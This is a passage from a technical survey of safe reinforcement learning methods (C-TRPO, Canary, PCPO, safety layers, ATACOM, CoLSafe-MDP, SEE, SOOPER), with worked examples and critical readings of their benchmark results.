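where z is the current slack and y the new one. This is zero when y = z and grows without bound as y approaches zero, so a trust region of any finite radius contains only safe policies. With β = 1 and Δ = 0.01, one update can use up at most about 13 percent of the slack.

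In the two-parameter example, at a cost of 19.5, CPO used all of the remaining slack of 0.5. C-TRPO with β = 1 would take the step (0.0998, 0.0003), which is almost parallel to the limit and raises the predicted cost by only 0.003. Its predicted gain in return is 0.30, compared with 0.46 for CPO. As β approaches zero, the C-TRPO update becomes the CPO update, and as β grows, it approaches an update that cannot raise the cost at all.

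This barrier affects only the steps, so it doesn't shift the best policy away from the limit as a log barrier in the objective does. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised learner, which makes infinitely small updates with exact gradients, never leaves the safe set and converges to the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the policy can represent every way of choosing actions.

The safety part of this result doesn't hold for the practical algorithm. The new policy's slack isn't known in advance, so the algorithm uses the same surrogate as CPO, and its worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's but with a smaller Δ. If the barrier term uses half the permitted distance, the excess of 140 in the earlier example falls to 99, just below the largest possible cost.

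Milosevic and colleagues also departed from their theory by basing the barrier term in their experiments on x log x instead of the logarithm, because it performed better. In the form their algorithm computes, this term equals z, the current slack, at the limit instead of becoming infinite. With β = 1 and Δ = 0.01, a policy whose slack is below 0.01 can therefore move all the way to the predicted limit in one update, much as it could under CPO.

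When C-TRPO exceeds the limit, it minimises cost alone until the policy's cost falls below 80 percent of the limit. Without this margin, a learner that started from an unsafe policy could get stuck at the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues compared ten algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten million steps and five runs each. Like Stooke and colleagues, they measured safety during training by adding up how far the iterates exceeded the limit. The table gives the final return, followed by this total. P3O adds a penalty with a fixed weight.

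| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 3,107 / 1,324 | 3,099 / 244 | 3,123 / 11 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,824 / 1,142 | 2,834 / 105 | 3,020 / 228 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5,570 / 117 | 5,513 / 186 | 5,492 / 0 |
| HopperVelocity | 1,696 / 3,568 | 1,669 / 1,056 | 1,634 / 14 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 / 2,247 | 30.3 / 1,466 | 0.9 / 1,368 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 / 2,532 | 20.9 / 2,460 | 5.7 / 1,215 |
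| PointPush | 0.7 / 2,701 | 0.9 / 2,626 | 0.7 / 832 |
| CarButton | 1.1 / 6,067 | 1.0 / 6,300 | 0.2 / 12,134 |

C-TRPO achieved about the same return as CPO in every task, and its total excess across the eight tasks was 27 percent lower. Nearly all of the reduction came from RacecarCircle and three of the four tasks with a speed limit. In the other three navigation tasks, the two methods were almost equally unsafe. P3O had less excess than C-TRPO in three of the four speed-limit tasks, at a similar return, but it learned little in RacecarCircle and PointGoal. Many of these figures are uncertain because each task had five runs. For instance, the interval for C-TRPO's excess in HopperVelocity is about 250 to 2,070.

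The 80-percent rule explains only part of C-TRPO's improvement over CPO. When Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the same rule and removed it from C-TRPO, C-TRPO still exceeded the cost limit by less in total. They also added random noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates in AntVelocity, and the violations grew with the noise.

### Canary, a limit on the probability of a costly episode

CPO and C-TRPO both limit the expected cost, whereas Tangri and Calliess extend CPO to the chance constraint P(C > ξ) ≤ ε, where C is the cost of an episode. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality. If C has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μ is below ξ, then

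P(C ≥ ξ) ≤ σ² / ( σ² + (ξ − μ)² ).

The chance constraint therefore holds whenever

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ξ.

For ε = 0.02 the square root is exactly 7, so the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean can be at most 80. TRC, the earlier trust-region method by Kim and Oh, assumes normally distributed costs, so its CVaR constraint at the same level requires a distance of only 2.4 standard deviations.

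Seven is the smallest number that works for every distribution. Suppose 98 percent of episodes cost about 78.6 and 2 percent cost 150. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 10, so 150 is seven standard deviations above the mean. A learner that has only the mean and the variance can't rule this case out.

CPO's surrogate works for sums of costs over steps, but a variance is not such a sum. Canary therefore tracks y, the cost so far in the episode. Without discounting, a step with cost c raises y² by c² + 2yc, so these increases add up to C² over an episode with total cost C. For example, costs of 1 and then 2 contribute 1 and 4 + 4, which add up to 9 = 3². The policy and the cost estimates need y as part of the state, as in Sauté RL. Canary can then predict the means of C and C² for a new policy and calculate the variance from them.

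The local problem has two constraints, one from Cantelli's inequality and one that keeps the mean cost within the limit. The second is necessary because Canary uses the squared form of the first, (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ξ − μ)², which a mean far above the limit also satisfies. With σ = 10 and a limit of 150, a policy with a mean of 220 would satisfy it. If no step in the trust region brings the mean within the limit, Canary minimises the mean. If a step can bring the mean within the limit but none can also satisfy the Cantelli constraint, Canary gets as close to satisfying that constraint as it can.

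Every episode helps to estimate the mean and variance, whereas counting violations or estimating the CVaR relies on the few episodes in the tail. This advantage requires most episodes to have some cost, so it disappears when costs are rare.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02 and 30 runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot had to run fast on limited energy. PointGoal is a version of the Safety-Gymnasium task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares to avoid. They compared Canary with CPO applied directly to the violation probability and with CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method that limits the CVaR. The table gives the violation probability, the share of runs that met the 2 percent cap, and the return.

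| Task | Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 3.8% / 0% / 123 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |

Canary was the safest method in every task, although CVaR-CPO met the cap equally often in PointGoal. Canary was also the most cautious of the three. In EcoAnt, its violation probability was only a tenth of the permitted level, and its reward was less than half that of CPO, which exceeded the cap in every run. These figures are averages over the second half of training, so they exclude the period when the policies were least safe.

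Canary was safe in EcoAnt and PointGoal even though every run settled at a point that violated its Cantelli constraint. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, instead of the required seven. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most about 2.6 and 3.8 percent, respectively. The actual probabilities were lower because the inequality allows for distributions much worse than the ones that occurred. Assuming a normal distribution would have given estimates that were far too low, at around one violation in a billion episodes for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal.

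Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to Canary, and the new bound has the same (1 − γ)² in its denominator. They ran their experiments with undiscounted costs (γ = 1), for which the bound is infinite.

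## Projecting policies and actions onto the safe set

CPO handles reward and cost together in a single local problem. A projection method handles reward first, ignoring the constraint, and then replaces the resulting policy or action with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. Projecting a policy changes its parameters once per update and limits the average cost of an episode. Projecting an action changes it before the agent takes it, which can limit the cost of every step.

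### A reward step followed by a correction

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the best-known method for policies, PCPO. Each update has two parts:

1. Take the trust-region step that raises the predicted return most, whatever it does to the cost.
2. If the predicted cost of the resulting policy is above the limit, move to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within it.

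PCPO treats the cost as linear in the parameters, as CPO does, so the whole update x has an explicit formula:

x = k H⁻¹∇J − max(0, (k ∇J_C · H⁻¹∇J + J_C − ξ) / (∇J_C · L⁻¹∇J_C)) × L⁻¹∇J_C

where k = √(2Δ / (∇J · H⁻¹∇J)). The first term is the reward step. The numerator of the fraction is the amount by which the predicted cost then exceeds the limit, and the correction removes exactly that amount. The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. It is the identity matrix for Euclidean distance between parameters, and the Fisher information matrix H for KL divergence between the policies' choices.

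The constraint printed in the paper omits the division by 1 − γ that appears in the exact formula for a change in cost. The omission is probably a slip, but implementing the constraint as printed with γ = 0.99 would understate every predicted change by a factor of 100.

The two-parameter example used for CPO shows the difference between the methods. H is the identity matrix, Δ = 0.005, the reward gradient is (3, 4), the cost gradient is (0, 10) and the cost limit is 20. PCPO's reward step is always (0.06, 0.08), which raises the predicted cost by 0.8.

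| Current cost | PCPO step | PCPO predicted cost | PCPO change in return | CPO change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.06, 0.08) | 15.8 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 19.5 | (0.06, 0.05) | 20 | +0.38 | +0.46 |
| 20.5 | (0.06, −0.05) | 20 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| 22 | (0.06, −0.20) | 20 | −0.62 | −0.40 |

Near the limit, CPO gains more because it takes the best feasible step, while PCPO takes the feasible step closest to its reward step. From a cost of 22, CPO's recovery step reaches only 21, while PCPO gets back to 20 in one update. PCPO's total step is 0.21 long, although the trust region allows only 0.1, because that limit applies only to the reward step. PCPO therefore moves furthest from its data when the policy is least safe. *CSPO* (2026) describes the trade-off as a simpler update in exchange for enforcing feasibility only after the reward step.

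The worst-case bounds reflect this. If the current policy is feasible and the projection uses KL divergence, the bound on the next policy's cost is the same as CPO's. With γ = 0.99 and a worst-state cost advantage of 0.1, the permitted excess is 14 for Δ = 0.0001, the value in Yang and colleagues' experiments. If the current policy is over the limit by b, the bound replaces Δ with

Δ + b² / (2 ∇J_C · H⁻¹∇J_C).

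At a cost of 22, this is 0.005 + 4/200 = 0.025, so the permitted excess is about 2.2 times that for a feasible policy.

### Wrong gradients and the choice of distance

The projection is only as accurate as the estimated cost gradient. Suppose the current cost is 19.5 and a batch with few unsafe episodes gives a gradient of (0, 5), half the true size. The predicted cost after the reward step is 19.9, so PCPO makes no correction, but the true cost rises to 20.3, above the limit.

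An error in the gradient's direction can do more harm. Suppose the cost is 22 and the estimated cost gradient is (8, −6). PCPO then takes the step (−0.10, 0.20), which should bring the cost to exactly 20 according to the estimate, but the true cost rises to 24. CPO's recovery step would use the same wrong gradient, but the trust region would shorten the step, and the cost would rise only to 22.6. PCPO also omits CPO's backtracking, which would at least catch a step that was too long.

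The choice of distance matters when the parameters differ in how strongly they affect behaviour. Let H have 1 and 4 on its diagonal, let the cost gradient be (10, 10), and suppose the reward step leaves the predicted cost 1 above the limit. Euclidean projection subtracts (0.05, 0.05) from the parameters, and KL projection subtracts (0.08, 0.02). Both lower the predicted cost by 1, but KL projection makes the larger change to the first parameter, which affects behaviour less.

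Euclidean projection can also get stuck. In the same example, suppose the policy is at the limit and the reward gradient is (1, 4). The reward step points along (1, 1), parallel to the cost gradient, so Euclidean projection cancels it completely and the policy stops changing. KL projection instead steps along (−1, 1), which raises the return without affecting the cost. This difference is why the two versions stop at different points, as Yang and colleagues prove.

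KL projection, however, depends on a good estimate of H, which is hard to get for large networks. In the experiments, Euclidean projection kept to the constraint better, while KL projection improved reward more steadily.

### PCPO and CPO in practice

Yang and colleagues originally tested PCPO on two traffic simulations and on the Gather and Circle tasks from the CPO paper. In one simulation, the agent controlled traffic lights and had to keep any light from staying red for more than seven seconds in a row. In the other, it controlled some of the cars at a bottleneck and had to avoid holding up human drivers for more than ten seconds. Yang and colleagues report that, averaged over the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations than existing methods and about 15 percent more reward. With the point-mass robot, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO in Circle and 15 times fewer in Gather,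 at the same reward.

Each task had only five runs, and the small trust region probably helped PCPO, because it limits the length of CPO's recovery steps but not of PCPO's projection. At Δ = 0.0001, CPO's recovery steps are a tenth as long as at Δ = 0.01, so a policy that starts out unsafe stays unsafe for many updates.

The advantage largely disappeared in a broader comparison. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks eight algorithms that share the same TRPO learner and reports results for 45 tasks. The robots range from a point mass to a humanoid, a drone and two robot arms. In most tasks they reach goals, push a ball, chase targets or defend an area among eight hazards. In the rest they reach goals among eight "ghosts" that drift towards them. CPO had the lower final cost in 25 tasks and PCPO in 20. Neither met the cost limit of zero in any task.

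PCPO's final cost was sometimes much lower than CPO's and sometimes much higher. When the drone had to reach goals among hazards, PCPO's final cost was 0.23 and CPO's was 1.02, but PCPO's return was only 5.0, compared with 18.4 for CPO. When the six-joint arm chased targets, PCPO's cost was 45.6 and CPO's was 17.0. TRPO with an ordinary multiplier had a lower final cost than both in 37 of the 45 tasks, usually with less reward.

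GUARD tests the two methods under different conditions from the original paper. Its trust region is 200 times larger (Δ = 0.02), which makes the linear predictions less accurate. Its cost limit is zero, so any policy that incurs some cost is infeasible, and the benchmark mostly measures how well the methods recover from infeasibility. With two seeds per task, a count of 25 to 20 is no evidence that either method is better.

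### A safety layer for single actions

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) applies the same geometry to actions. The machines it covers have measurable safety signals, such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall, that must each stay within a threshold at every step. Before policy training, a small neural network learns how sensitive a signal is to each control. If the signal is now c and the network's output for the current state is the vector v, the predicted signal after action a is c + v · a.

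The safety layer sits between the policy and the machine. It solves a small quadratic problem: find the action closest to a whose predicted signal is at most b. For one constraint the answer is

a − max(0, (c + v · a − b) / (v · v)) × v.

This is PCPO's Euclidean correction with an action in place of the parameters.

For example, suppose the signal is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4 and the sensitivities v are (0.2, 0.1). The policy proposes the action (1, 0.5), which gives a predicted signal of 0.55. This exceeds the threshold by 0.15, and v · v is 0.05, so the layer subtracts 3 × (0.2, 0.1) from the action. The machine carries out (0.4, 0.2), which has a predicted signal of 0.4.

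With several constraints, Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one needs correcting at a time, and they adjust the action only for the constraint with the largest multiplier. This assumption can fail in the corner of a room, where a robot could be heading for two walls at once and a correction for one wall may do nothing about the other. They saw no problems near corners in their experiments, but suggest modelling the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal if such problems arise.

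They tested the layer with DDPG, a policy-gradient method for deterministic policies. A ball had to follow a target in one or three dimensions, and a spaceship had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. With the safety layer, the agent never violated the constraints in any of the four tasks over ten seeds. Penalising it for going near the walls instead left many violations at every setting tried. The layer also sped up learning. The spaceship learned its tasks only with the layer, because without it most episodes ended at a wall before the ship found the target.

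Three details qualify the count of zero violations. The plotted counts come from evaluation episodes, which Dalal and colleagues used to track progress during training. The sensitivity network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and any of these episodes that ended at a wall had already broken the constraint. The layer also enforced a stricter threshold than the one used to count violations. For instance, the ball could move between 0 and 1, but the layer began to correct it outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

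That margin is essential for any system with inertia, because the layer predicts only one step ahead. The car that needs 40 metres to stop would need a margin of at least 40 metres. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the goal may be unattainable in general, and restrict their claim to systems where adjusting one or a few actions is enough.

When each random training episode repeated a single action, the network's predictions were more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Dalal and colleagues conclude that varied data matter more than a low prediction error. They also found no benefit in continuing to train the network alongside the policy. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) does train the two together, because a changing policy visits states that the old data do not cover.

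GUARD shows where the linear model breaks down. The table gives the return and final cost for reaching goals among eight hazards.

| Robot | TRPO, no constraint | CPO | PCPO | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2 / 7.5 | 25.9 / 3.2 | 24.9 / 3.7 | 19.1 / 3.5 |
| Drone | 19.6 / 1.7 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 5.0 / 0.2 | 11.0 / 0.2 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9 / 23.9 | 16.3 / 22.1 | 21.5 / 16.3 | 4.2 / 0.5 |
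| Walker | 56.7 / 9.8 | 51.9 / 8.0 | 55.0 / 10.0 | 40.0 / 12.7 |
| Ant | 59.4 / 8.0 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 60.4 / 8.9 | 24.1 / 46.0 |

The layer nearly eliminated the arm's cost, but also most of its reward. With the four-legged ant, it raised the cost to almost six times that of an unconstrained learner. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the ant's highly nonlinear dynamics. When the sensitivity vector is wrong, the layer pushes the action in an arbitrary direction at every step. In GUARD, the layer's training data come from an initial third of training that runs without constraints, so even its successes are not safe exploration.

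### ATACOM and directional constraints

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", replaces the learned one-step model with knowledge of the machine. It needs an equation for how the state changes, of the form f(s) + G(s) × action, and a formula for each constraint, written so that k(s) ≤ 0 means safe. It then adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 and requires k(s) + μ = 0. The states and slacks that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. As long as the system moves along directions tangent to this surface, the equation continues to hold and the machine stays safe. The action sent to the machine has three parts:

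- a term that cancels any drift off the surface;
- a term that pulls the system back if an error has moved it off the surface;
- the agent's own action, converted into a movement along the surface.

In a simple example of this conversion, the agent controls a cart's velocity and must keep it from hitting a wall. The slack μ is the distance to the wall, and ATACOM lets it change only at a rate proportional to α(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1, which is zero at the wall. With a tangent direction of length one, the cart's velocity is the agent's action multiplied by α/√(1 + α²). For β = 1, this factor is 0.999 at 3 metres from the wall, 0.86 at 1 metre and 0.10 at 10 centimetres, so the cart can approach the wall but never reach it. A smaller β makes the cart slow down farther from the wall.

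The agent can therefore choose any action without solving an optimisation problem at each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends the method to mobile robots and uses learned distance functions for obstacles with complex shapes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) proves that the system converges to the surface and that disturbances cause only bounded violations, and demonstrates the method on a real robot playing air hockey. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) uses ATACOM to filter the actions of a large pretrained robot model.

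The cart's factor of 0.10 also applies when the agent tries to back away from the wall, so a robot that gets close to a constraint tends to stay there. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* corrects this. Before each action, the algorithm calculates whether the action would bring the system closer to each constraint, and ignores any constraint the system would move away from. The cart then approaches the wall at 10 percent of the requested speed but retreats at nearly full speed. The guarantee is unchanged if the model is perfect.

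The experiments covered three simulated tasks with 15 seeds each. An industrial KUKA arm had to hit a puck into a goal, a simpler three-joint arm did the same in a plane, and a quadrotor followed a target around a figure of eight with a pillar in the way. Directional constraints made learning faster in all three tasks. They generally reduced violations or left them unchanged, except in the first epochs, when the robots moved more freely. Violations stayed close to zero but did not disappear. The KUKA arm's faster strokes caused small violations because the model leaves out the motors' torques and the low-level controller. The violation measure sums how far the state exceeds each constraint, so brief, shallow violations add little to the total.

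A variant of ATACOM learns the constraint from data instead of requiring a formula. Directional constraints sped up this variant when the planar arm was controlled by velocity, but had no clear effect when it was controlled by acceleration. The variant also has to encounter violations before it can predict them, so it loses much of the original method's advantage.

### Knowledge required and demands met

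| Method | What it needs | What it limits | Main cause of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | episodes from the current policy | average cost of an episode | wrong cost gradient, long corrections |
| Safety layer | a measurable signal and varied one-step data | cost at every step | inertia, nonlinear dynamics |
| ATACOM | known dynamics and constraint formulas | cost at every step | errors in the model |

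PCPO needs the least prior knowledge and satisfies the weakest safety requirement. ATACOM and the safety layer suit the GSE problem's step constraint, and the safety layer's formula still works if the threshold b changes from step to step. Setting b to the remaining budget could enforce an almost-sure episode limit, provided a safe action is always available. But neither method solves the GSE problem as stated, where the safety cost is unknown at the start. ATACOM assumes the cost function is known, and the safety layer needs data collected in advance to learn its model. The layer also uses the model's best estimate without accounting for its uncertainty, so it has no guarantee like MASE's.

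### Corrected actions and the policy gradient

Projecting an action onto the safe set creates a mismatch between learning and behaviour, because the policy proposes one action and the machine carries out another. Projecting the policy itself avoids this, since the agent runs the projected policy as it is.

In the safety-layer example, the proposals (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) both become (0.4, 0.2). They earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the proposal closer to the safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. If the best action lies well inside the safe set, a policy that proposes unsafe actions may never find it, because the gradient towards the safe set is zero.

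The learner can treat the correction as part of the environment and learn the value of each proposed action. The estimated value is then flat in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Alternatively, the learner can treat the correction as the policy's last layer, learn the value of corrected actions, and differentiate through the projection. The derivative of the projection then removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary.

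Leaving that derivative out is worse, because the gradient of a deterministic policy is then generally biased, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) shows. Suppose the sensitivities are (0.2, 0.1) and the reward depends only on the first control, with gradient (1, 0). Because of the projection, raising the first control changes the executed action by (0.2, −0.4) per unit. A learner that ignores this overestimates the improvement by a factor of five.

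For stochastic policies, the gradient is unbiased if the learner uses the log-probability of the action the policy proposed and the reward from the action the machine carried out. Markgraf and colleagues prove that if the learner also estimates only state values, as A2C does, both treatments of the correction produce identical updates, but their proof does not cover PPO.

Aliasing remains, and the usual response is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Markgraf and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With A2C, the penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and the quadrotor and helped slightly on the energy system. It slightly hurt navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and actions near the boundary are therefore useful.

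With TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, treating the correction as part of the environment usually worked better than differentiating through the projection, which failed to converge in several runs. Adding penalty terms fixed this, and the best version with penalties matched or beat the environment-based method in all four tasks. These scores are for the best of four penalty weights, and differentiating through the projection took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

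## Learned models, pessimistic predictions and fallback policies

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues uses a single model of the machine. A more cautious approach is to keep every model that fits the data so far. The agent may then take only actions that would be safe under the worst of these models. It looks for new data where their predictions differ, which rules some of the models out.

Suppose an engineer has three models of a car, which predict that it needs 20, 25 or 30 metres to stop from its usual speed, and knows only that one of them is right. The car must then brake 30 metres before every obstacle. A test stop on an empty road can narrow down the models, while cruising along it can't, because all three predict the same thing. If the car stops in 21 metres and the measurement can be wrong by up to 2 metres, only the 20-metre model is left, and the car can brake 10 metres later.

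These methods are pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward. The agent treats an unexplored route as dangerous until data indicate that it is safe, then assumes that its reward may be high and explores it. A policy-gradient learner can also use the learned model as a simulator, trying unsafe behaviour there without doing any damage.

### Pessimistic and optimistic safe sets

SafeMDP, the 2016 algorithm that requires new states to be safe, reachable and returnable, only explores. SNO-MDP, from 2020, explores in the same way and then maximises reward within the area it has certified. It keeps track of two sets of states:

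- The pessimistic set contains the states that meet the threshold even at the upper end of their error bars. The agent moves only within this set.
- The optimistic set contains the states that could still turn out to be safe.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4. A cell with an estimated cost range of 0.1–0.2 is in both sets, and one with a range of 0.5–0.7 is in neither. A cell with a range of 0.25–0.45 is only in the optimistic set. If measurements nearby narrow that range to 0.28–0.36, the cell joins the pessimistic set, provided the agent can get there and back. If they narrow it to 0.42–0.44, the cell leaves the optimistic set.

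A rover could spend weeks refining its estimates in the middle of a plateau without opening up any new ground. To avoid this, CoLSafe-MDP, a 2026 algorithm by Murali and colleagues that follows the same plan as SNO-MDP, looks for expanders. These are certified states from which a single action leads to a state in the optimistic set but not yet in the pessimistic one. The agent goes to the expander with the widest error bar, measures, and recalculates both sets. It also keeps the tightest bounds it has ever had, so a state never loses its certification. For example, if one calculation puts a cost between 0.1 and 0.3 and the next puts it between 0.15 and 0.35, the agent uses 0.15 to 0.3.

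Exploration ends when all the error bars in the pessimistic set are narrow enough. The agent then plans for the highest reward, assuming each state's reward is at the upper end of its error bar. SNO-MDP can also stop expanding the pessimistic set early if the best route under optimistic assumptions already lies inside it.

### A faster estimator for finite worlds

SafeMDP and SNO-MDP both calculate their error bars with Gaussian processes. The computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data makes each update about eight times slower. This is a problem for a planetary rover with a small onboard computer.

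CoLSafe-MDP instead averages the measurements within a distance λ of each state. It stores three running totals for each state: the weighted sum of nearby measurements, the sum of their weights, and the sum of the squared weights. The estimate is the first total divided by the second, and the error bar depends on the last two. If a state has two nearby measurements, 0.2 and 0.3, each with a weight of 1, its totals are 0.5, 2 and 2, and its estimate is 0.25. A new measurement of 0.1 with the same weight changes the totals to 0.6, 3 and 3 and the estimate to 0.2. The update takes the same time however many measurements came before, and it affects only the states within λ of the new one. Recalculating the safe sets still takes longer on a larger map.

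The algorithm plans its routes on a map, so it has to know exactly where every action leads. However much data it collects, its error bar never falls below Lλ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the cost. In their grid-world experiments, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08 and λ = 1, with noise of 0.04 and a failure probability of 5 percent. For a 20 by 20 grid, their formula gives these error bars:

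| Nearby measurements | Error bar |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| no limit | 0.08 |

This floor also limits how tight the reward guarantee can be. Murali and colleagues prove that the final policy's return is within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best return in the safe area, where β is the error bar at which exploration stops. Since β must exceed 0.08 and γ is 0.99, this bound is always more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100.

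The time limit on exploration is similarly loose. Stopping at β = 0.1 takes about 100 measurements near each of the 400 cells, and each measurement can require a journey of up to 38 moves if the whole grid is safe. The worst case is therefore about 1.5 million moves. Murali and colleagues note that exploration is faster in practice, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring cells.

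In the grid worlds, neither CoLSafe-MDP nor SNO-MDP broke the constraint, and the two found similarly good rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more measurements, but its computing time stayed nearly flat between 50 and 300 iterations while SNO-MDP's rose steeply.

The other test used random rewards and elevation data from a cratered area of Mars, divided into a 40 by 40 grid. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, which excluded a sixth of the cells.

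| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Exploitation time | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The count of 1,979 cannot be right as it stands, because the map has only 1,600 cells and about 1,330 of them are safe, so the claim that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many states is unreliable. SNO-MDP also ran with its early-stopping rule, which is designed to leave part of the map uncertified, but its low reward suggests it stopped too soon.

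The terrain also partly explains the lack of violations on Mars. Murali and colleagues kept L = 0.08 from the artificial grids. If cells are one unit apart, this means level ground takes at least seven cells to steepen to 29 degrees, which may not be true at a crater rim. The safety theorem doesn't apply where the ground steepens faster.

### Where expansion stops

A larger safe area yields more data, which makes the model more accurate, which in turn enlarges the safe area. In their 2026 analysis of feasible zones, Yang and colleagues ask where this process ends. In their framework, an uncertain model assigns to each state and action a set of possible next states. Every such model has a maximum feasible zone, the largest zone the agent can always stay inside, whichever of the possible next states occurs. Every zone also has a least uncertain model, the one left after data from the whole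 zone have ruled out every transition they can.

Yang and colleagues' method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), computes the largest zone for the current model, collects data there, removes from the model the transitions that the data contradict, and repeats. They prove that the zone never shrinks, the model never becomes less certain, and both converge to an equilibrium where neither can improve the other.

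This kind of exploration can stop before it has tried everything that is safe. Suppose a car must stop within 45 metres, its speed can be set only in steps of 10 km/h, and its stopping distance grows by at most 1.5 metres per km/h. It stops in 16 metres from 50 km/h, so it needs at most 31 metres from 60 km/h and may try that speed. It stops in 23 metres from 60 km/h, so it needs at most 38 from 70 and may try that too. From 70 km/h it stops in 32 metres, which makes the worst case 47 metres at 80 km/h. The car must therefore not try 80 km/h, even if it would really stop in 41 metres, and no test at lower speeds can show that 80 km/h is safe. If the engineer could justify a limit of 1 metre per km/h instead of 1.5, the worst case would be 42 metres and the car could try 80 km/h, so the equilibrium depends on the assumptions as well as on the environment.

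Finding the least uncertain model exactly is as hard as the clique problem, a standard NP-hard problem about finding groups in a network whose members are all connected to each other. It is hard because a possible transition may be consistent with each measurement separately and still not fit into any complete model. SEE's practical version removes only the transitions that a simpler test rules out, so it may leave the model more uncertain than necessary. This makes the agent more cautious but not less safe. On classic control tasks, SEE reached its equilibrium within a few iterations without any violations. The theory assumes that the agent can start an episode in any state it chooses.

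### SOOPER and the switch to a fallback policy

A race car's position and speed vary continuously, so a learner can't keep a list of certified states. SOOPER, the 2026 algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, asks instead whether a cautious fallback policy could still finish the episode within the cost limit. Before each action, the agent does the following:

1. It adds up the safety cost of the episode so far, C_h.
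2. It estimates Q(s_h, a_h), a pessimistic figure for the cost of taking the proposed action now and following the fallback policy from then on.
3. If C_h + γ^h Q(s_h, a_h) is below the limit ξ, it takes the action.
4. Otherwise, it hands control to the fallback policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the cost limit is 10, the car has incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible. Cutting a corner would add 1, and the fallback policy would then add at most 4.5, for a total of at most 9.5, so the car cuts the corner. The next proposed action would add 2, followed by at most 4 under the fallback policy. Added to the 5 already incurred, this could bring the total to 11, so the fallback policy takes over. The episode's total cost stays within 9.5 because the previous check already allowed for a switch at this point.

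Finding the worst of all the plausible models is too hard to do exactly, so SOOPER simulates the fallback policy in its average model and adds a penalty to the cost of every step:

Q(s, a) = E[ the discounted sum of g(s, a) + w × σ(s, a) ]

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state. Wendl and colleagues derive a weight w large enough to cover the worst model, but it is enormous. If costs are at most 1, γ is 0.99, the system has seven state variables and random noise of 0.1, and the error bars are two standard deviations wide, then w is about 7,200. Even an uncertainty of 0.0001 at each step would add about 72 to a discounted cost that cannot exceed 100. In the experiments the weight is therefore a setting. On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, larger weights made the constraint hold more reliably with little loss of reward.

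SOOPER limits the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode may exceed the limit. It therefore doesn't solve the GSE problem. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on individual states as future work.

SOOPER's safety proof also appears not to account for the problem with random outcomes that Brahmanage and Kumar designed their budget rule to avoid. In the earlier example, chance leads either to state A, with an unavoidable cost of 1, or to state B, where the agent can choose any cost from 0 to 1. Suppose the limit is 0.6. The fallback policy would choose 0 in B, so its expected cost is 0.5 and the first action passes SOOPER's check. In B, however, the check then lets the agent choose a cost of 0.59, which raises the expected cost to about 0.8, above the limit. The proof treats switching to the fallback policy and not switching as separate cases, but here chance determines which one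 occurs. The proof holds when the environment and the starting state are not random, and SOOPER's uncertainty penalty leaves some slack in other cases.

### Simulated episodes and the exploration bonus

Between real episodes, SOOPER improves its policy inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the fallback policy would take over. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there.

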